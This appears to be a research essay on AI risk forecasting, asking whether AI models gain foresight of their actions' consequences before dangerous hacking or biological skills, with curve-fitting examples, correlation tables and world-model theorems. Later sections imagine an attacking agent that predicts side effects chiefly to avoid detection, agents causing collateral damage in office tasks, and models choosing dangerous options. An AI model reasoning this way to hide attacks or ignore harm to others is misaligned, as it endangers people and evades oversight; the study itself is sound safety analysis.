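Yes, two skills can both correlate perfectly with general capability while one becomes usable a year or more before the other. Real skills also follow general capability only loosely, so some capable models will be worse at foresight than their index scores suggest. The best objection is that an AI would need to predict the effects of its actions to carry out a complicated attack. This is probably true, but it would only need to predict the effects that help or hinder the attack.

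### Two skills that depend only on the ECI

Suppose that a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, and foresight of consequences both depend only on a model's ECI, through the S-shaped curves that Epoch AI fits to benchmarks. The success rate at each skill is σ(*s*(*E* − *D*)), where *E* is the model's ECI, *D* is the ECI at which a model succeeds half the time, and *s* is the slope. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that *D* is 155 for the dangerous skill and 165 for foresight, and that *s* is 0.2 per point for both.

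| Model's ECI | Dangerous skill | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 12% | 2% |
| 155 | 50% | 12% |
| 165 | 88% | 50% |
| 175 | 98% | 88% |
| 180 | 99% | 95% |

Any model that is better at attacking is also better at foreseeing the consequences, so the rank correlation between the two skills is 1. But a model at 155 on the shared factor succeeds in half of its attacks and foresees only 12% of their consequences.

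The speed of progress is the only input taken from real data. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, gaining the 10 points between the two skills would take about 8.6 months. At 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without this kind of reasoning, it would take 20 months.

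Skills that follow the same factor have arrived almost two years apart before. In March 2023, GPT-4 could solve nearly all school word problems but almost none of the mock AIME competition problems. The first model in Epoch AI's data to solve more than half of the mock AIME problems was o1, released 21 months later. Both tests cover maths, and Epoch's index uses scores on both to estimate the same capability.

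The invented slope is also realistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, got 7% on the mock AIME, and GPT-5, at 150, got 87%. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.22. The same calculation for the word problems, using LLaMA-7B and GPT-4, gives about 0.15.

### How reliable each skill has to be

A 50% success rate may be high enough for a dangerous skill to matter but too low for foresight to be useful. An attacker can often try again after failing, while an agent that overlooks a disastrous side effect may not get another chance.

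On a logistic curve, a model reaches success rate *p* at an ECI of

*E* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *s*.

For 95% reliability, the second term is ln(19)/0.2, or about 14.7 points. Foresight would arrive at an ECI of 179.7, which is 12.6 months after it reached 50% reliability and about 21 months after the dangerous skill. If foresight had to be 99% reliable, it would arrive 19.7 months after it reached 50%.

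Lowering the threshold for the dangerous skill has the opposite effect. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate for the dangerous skill reaches 30% about 4.2 points before it reaches 50%, so using the lower threshold moves the skill's arrival forward by 3.6 months.

If the two difficulties are swapped, foresight reaches 50% at an ECI of 155 and the dangerous skill does so at 165. Foresight then arrives 8.6 months before the dangerous skill, and the correlation is still perfect. But if foresight has to be 95% reliable, it doesn't reach that level until an ECI of 169.7, about four months after the dangerous skill reaches 50%. With these slopes, the difficulty of foresight would have to be at least 14.7 points lower than that of the dangerous skill for reliable foresight to come first.

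The argument from the first section therefore also has to assume that, as general capability rises, foresight becomes reliable before the dangerous skill becomes usable. Otherwise, a model able to cause a catastrophe might not foresee it, even if skills rise together, foresight is one of them, and catastrophe requires high general capability.

It is plausible that models will foresee some harms before they can cause them. Knowing that shutting down a hospital's computers endangers patients takes far less skill than breaking into them, so models could presumably predict this harm long before they could cause it. This order is much less plausible for indirect effects, such as when a change to one piece of software disables a water company nobody knew was using it. Developers may also find hacking easier to train than foresight of open-ended side effects, because they can test whether an exploit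 works but have no answer key for side effects. Some kinds of foresight are probably harder than others, so some may arrive before a given dangerous skill and others after it.

Foresight may not follow the factor at all for disasters that come from a sudden break in a trend, since Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models can be worse at forecasting such events.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. The gaps between ECI scores depend on assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, and other curves would fit about as well. But he accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order.

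This objection doesn't affect the order in which two skills arrive. Stretching or squeezing the scale moves a threshold and the models near it together, so the leading models would still pass each threshold on the same date. The predicted lag in months is less certain because it assumes that the index will keep rising at 14 points a year. The extra wait for 95% reliability also depends on the shape of the curve. It would be 11.2 months instead of 12.6 if the curve were based on the normal distribution and equally steep in the middle.

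### Capable models with poor foresight

Real models also depart from the trend. If general capability and forecasting accuracy both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of ρ, a model that is *z* standard deviations above average in capability has a below-average forecasting score with probability

Φ(−ρ*z* / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The model's expected forecasting score is ρ*z*, and the square root is the typical size of the residual.

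The table applies this to Lee and colleagues' two correlations with the ECI and to two results from *CivWorldBench*, which uses a different general index and only 11 models.

| Measure | Correlation | Chance of a below-average score, 1 SD above average in capability | Same, 2 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 0.68 | 18% | 3% |
| ForecastBench-Sim | 0.48 | 29% | 14% |
| *CivWorldBench*, all tasks combined | 0.76 | 12% | 1% |
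| *CivWorldBench*, direction of effects | 0.34 | 36% | 23% |

The last row comes closest to foreseeing the effects of an action, and it has the weakest correlation and the most exceptions. The margins of error are large in every row. Given the 95% interval for the ForecastBench correlation, the 18% could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. Some of the exceptions are also due to luck in the scores. A rough correction for luck gives a correlation of 0.76, which lowers the 18% to 12%.

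Other considerations raise the 18% figure, which applies to a group of models that differ widely in capability. Halving the spread in capability lowers the correlation to about 0.42, and a model one standard deviation above the narrower group's average capability would then have a 32% chance of being a below-average forecaster. The chance that at least one capable model scores below average also rises with the number of such models. If five models each had an 18% chance and their residuals were independent, it would be 63%. Models from one developer probably share some weaknesses, so their residuals aren't fully independent, but the average becomes less reassuring as more developers reach a dangerous level of capability.

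The argument also covers models that have a dangerous skill, and these may not be the models with the highest index scores. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 (an invented figure) with the dangerous skill and at 0.68 with forecasting. If general capability is the only link between the two skills, they would correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.68 ≈ 0.54. A model one standard deviation above average in the dangerous skill would then have a 26% chance of being a below-average forecaster.

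A model can score below average and still have some foresight, because the average is that of the models tested and rises as models improve. A below-average forecaster in a strong group might still see an obvious disaster coming that an above-average one in a weak group would miss.

### Does hacking skill follow general capability?

Hacking skill has risen along with general capability but has recently jumped above its own trend. The best evidence comes from the Cyber ECI, one of Epoch AI's indices for particular domains. Epoch's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses an early version that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known weakness.

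On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). If the swapped example were true and foresight had an 8.6-month head start, a seven-month jump in hacking would remove most of that lead.

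These leads are relative to the calendar, not to general capability as a residual would be, so a model could be ahead of schedule in hacking because it is ahead in everything. Epoch's table of general scores has no entry for Mythos Preview, so we can't use it to work out how much of the seven months is specific to hacking. The table gives GPT-5.5 an ECI of 158.7. A straight line through the highest scores since September 2024 reaches about 160 at that model's release, so its general capability was roughly on schedule or slightly behind. Its lead in hacking therefore looks specific to hacking, although its ECI is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, which is equivalent to two months.

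Neither Epoch's analysis of Mythos nor its description of the domain indices gives a correlation between the Cyber ECI and the general one. Some of the underlying scores fit the idea that hacking skill rises with general capability. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, both with an ECI of about 153, completed none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, at 158, completed 17%, and Mythos Preview completed 29%. But only three of these models have known index scores, which is far too few for a useful correlation.

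The way Epoch constructs the Cyber ECI also hides any long-run difference in speed between hacking and general capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index rises at the same overall pace as the general one. The joint fit adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set. If hacking scores climbed unusually fast as general capability grew, the fit would give the hacking benchmarks steep curves. On a steep curve, a large gain in score corresponds to a small gain in capability, so the hacking index would still rise by about 14 points a year. The index can show a sudden jump by one model or company, but not whether hacking has steadily outpaced other skills.

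Hacking also involves more than one skill, since an attacker has to find a weakness before exploiting it. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting weaknesses, but that its advantage in finding them is much less clear. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So at least part of a dangerous skill may not require high general capability, which is what premise 3 of the argument assumes. But AISLE's claim may not extend to finding a weakness in a large program, which is harder than recognising one that someone else has pointed to.

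### Why time horizons don't convert into index points

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking skill in time horizons like METR's, but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend or a one-off break.

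Converting Mythos's hacking horizon into an ECI score would assume that hacking and general capability always rise together in a fixed ratio, which is the point in question. With the ECI rising 14 points a year and hacking horizons doubling every 4.7 months, each doubling corresponds to about 5.5 points. That is close to the 5 points Epoch gave for METR's time horizons when it launched the ECI, but the figure comes from comparing two trends over the same period.

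Time horizons grow by doubling, while the ECI grows by adding points. Lewis notes that if time horizons measured capability on a linear scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all earlier progress in AI combined. He thinks the two measures show nearly the same progress on different scales. AISI also warns that human working time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for an AI.

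AISI can barely measure the longest horizons. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though AISI limited the amount of text each model could process. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Both models beat the trend, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

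AISI also compares its trend with METR's results on software engineering, where it estimates that horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, a similar pace. One would expect this if skill at hacking follows general capability, or at least skill at programming. But this is weak evidence, because two skills can improve at the same speed for different reasons, and matching speeds don't show that the models best at one are also best at the other.

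### Does biological skill follow it?

Biological skill has also improved as models have become more capable. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks. On text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the best score rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as the ECI. SecureBio reports that leading models have surpassed its human expert baselines and are still improving.

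SecureBio's announcement gives no correlation between its index and the ECI. A correlation across several years of models would almost certainly be high, because both measures have risen over time. It is harder to tell whether models of similar age and capability differ much in biology. Refusals make this difficult to test, since a model that declines dangerous questions can look less knowledgeable than it is.

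*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates a model's operational knowledge of hazards unless the test separates the two. Most of its 3,773 biology and chemistry questions cover prerequisite science. Models did worse on a subset of 138 questions chosen for what the knowledge would enable someone to do, by as much as 16.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14.8 for Kimi K3.

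Lower scores on a subset don't mean that the subset follows a different factor. Claude 3 Haiku has an ECI of about 118 and Kimi K3 about 157, yet their scores dropped by a similar amount on the subset. The subset could test a harder skill on the same factor, one that arrives later than general biology but still improves with it. If so, a model would become good at biology some time before it became dangerous, but this doesn't show whether it would gain foresight in between.

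### The reply from competence

The strongest objection to all of this is that the dangerous skill can't be separated from foresight. A complicated attack takes many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. An agent with no idea what its actions would do could hardly manage this by luck. A catastrophe would presumably take more steps and more planning, so an agent able to cause one would have to be very good at predicting consequences.

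Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They describe an environment by its states and the probabilities *P* that an action in one state leads to another. A goal is a series of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such series. An agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

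They show that such an agent's behaviour contains a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. Their method offers the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Its first action reveals which way it is treating as more likely to work, much as a gambler's choice between two bets reveals something about the odds the gambler has in mind. Enough of these choices determine each probability to within

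√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error shrinks as *n* grows, even for an agent that fails often. So an agent that can pursue very long plans must have learned an accurate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them, though the model one can extract from a randomised agent is less accurate. These results support the reply much better than an appeal to what "intelligence" means.

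But the guarantee is weakest for rare events. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 10% on goals with up to 51 subgoals. If an action leads to some result half the time, the formula gives a maximum error of about 10.5 percentage points. If the action leads to a disaster 0.1% of the time, the maximum error is about 0.67 percentage points, nearly seven times the true probability, so the agent could be this competent and still act as if the disaster were impossible. The theorem would rule that out only if the agent could handle goals with more than 2,200 subgoals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn about improbable events.

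They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of the world. This matters because some disasters take very few steps. For instance, an agent with control of a power grid could cause a blackout with one command, because its access makes up for skill it would otherwise need.

The theorem assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so nothing in its world is irreversible. This is a poor fit for catastrophes such as human extinction, and even for smaller losses such as deleting the only copy of the payroll records. Some version of the proof might work without the assumption, but the current one doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, where foresight is most needed.

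### Effects that don't bear on the goal

A deeper problem for the reply is that an agent may need to model only a small part of the world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, prove that agents able to carry out a wide range of instructions must have partial world models. These make good predictions about the situations and actions that help achieve what the user intends. In tests with a robot at a table, agents with partial models also earned higher rewards than agents with full ones, because they had fewer actions to search through.

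Earlier work explains why training might not teach a model to predict side effects. In reinforcement learning, an agent often plans by estimating the value of each state, meaning the reward it expects from there on. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models of the world equivalent if they produce the same updates to these estimates. The paper argues that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is useful for planning, even if it predicts less of what will happen.

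Suppose an agent earns a reward *r* for copying files from a company's server, and that doing so has a probability *p* of crashing a hospital's booking system. The value of copying the files is

*r* + γ[*p* · *v*(crashed) + (1 − *p*) · *v*(working)],

where *v* is the value of each resulting state and γ is a discount for future rewards. If the agent can earn as much afterwards whether or not the system crashes, the two values are the same number *v*, and the formula reduces to *r* + γ*v* for any *p*. A model that puts the chance of a crash at zero is then as good for planning as one that puts it at 90%. Training on reward alone gives the agent no reason to learn the difference. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the ability to disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task as a strength of the method. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise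 says that an agent's world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

This answer is weaker for language models because they learn from more than reward. Their pretraining text includes a great deal about hospitals and what happens when their computers fail, so a language-model agent could probably describe the danger if asked. The argument from value equivalence then applies more to what the agent considers while it works than to what it knows. This fits the finding that agents completing similar shares of their office tasks differ in how much collateral damage they cause, by nearly fivefold at the extremes, though those agents may have foreseen some of the damage and thought it acceptable.

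Side effects can also matter to the agent's own plan. An attacker that wants to stay hidden has a reason to predict whether its attack would crash a hospital system, because a crash would attract attention. So a competent agent should foresee harms that would expose or obstruct it. Its competence gives much less reason to expect that it will foresee harms that appear after the task is over, or that affect people who can't interfere.

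The reply from competence works best when harm is the goal. An agent trying to start a pandemic would have to predict infections and deaths, because its plan would depend on them. But its foresight wouldn't protect anyone, because it would use its predictions to make the attack succeed. Greater capability also doesn't seem to make models much less willing to do such things. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous options in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour.
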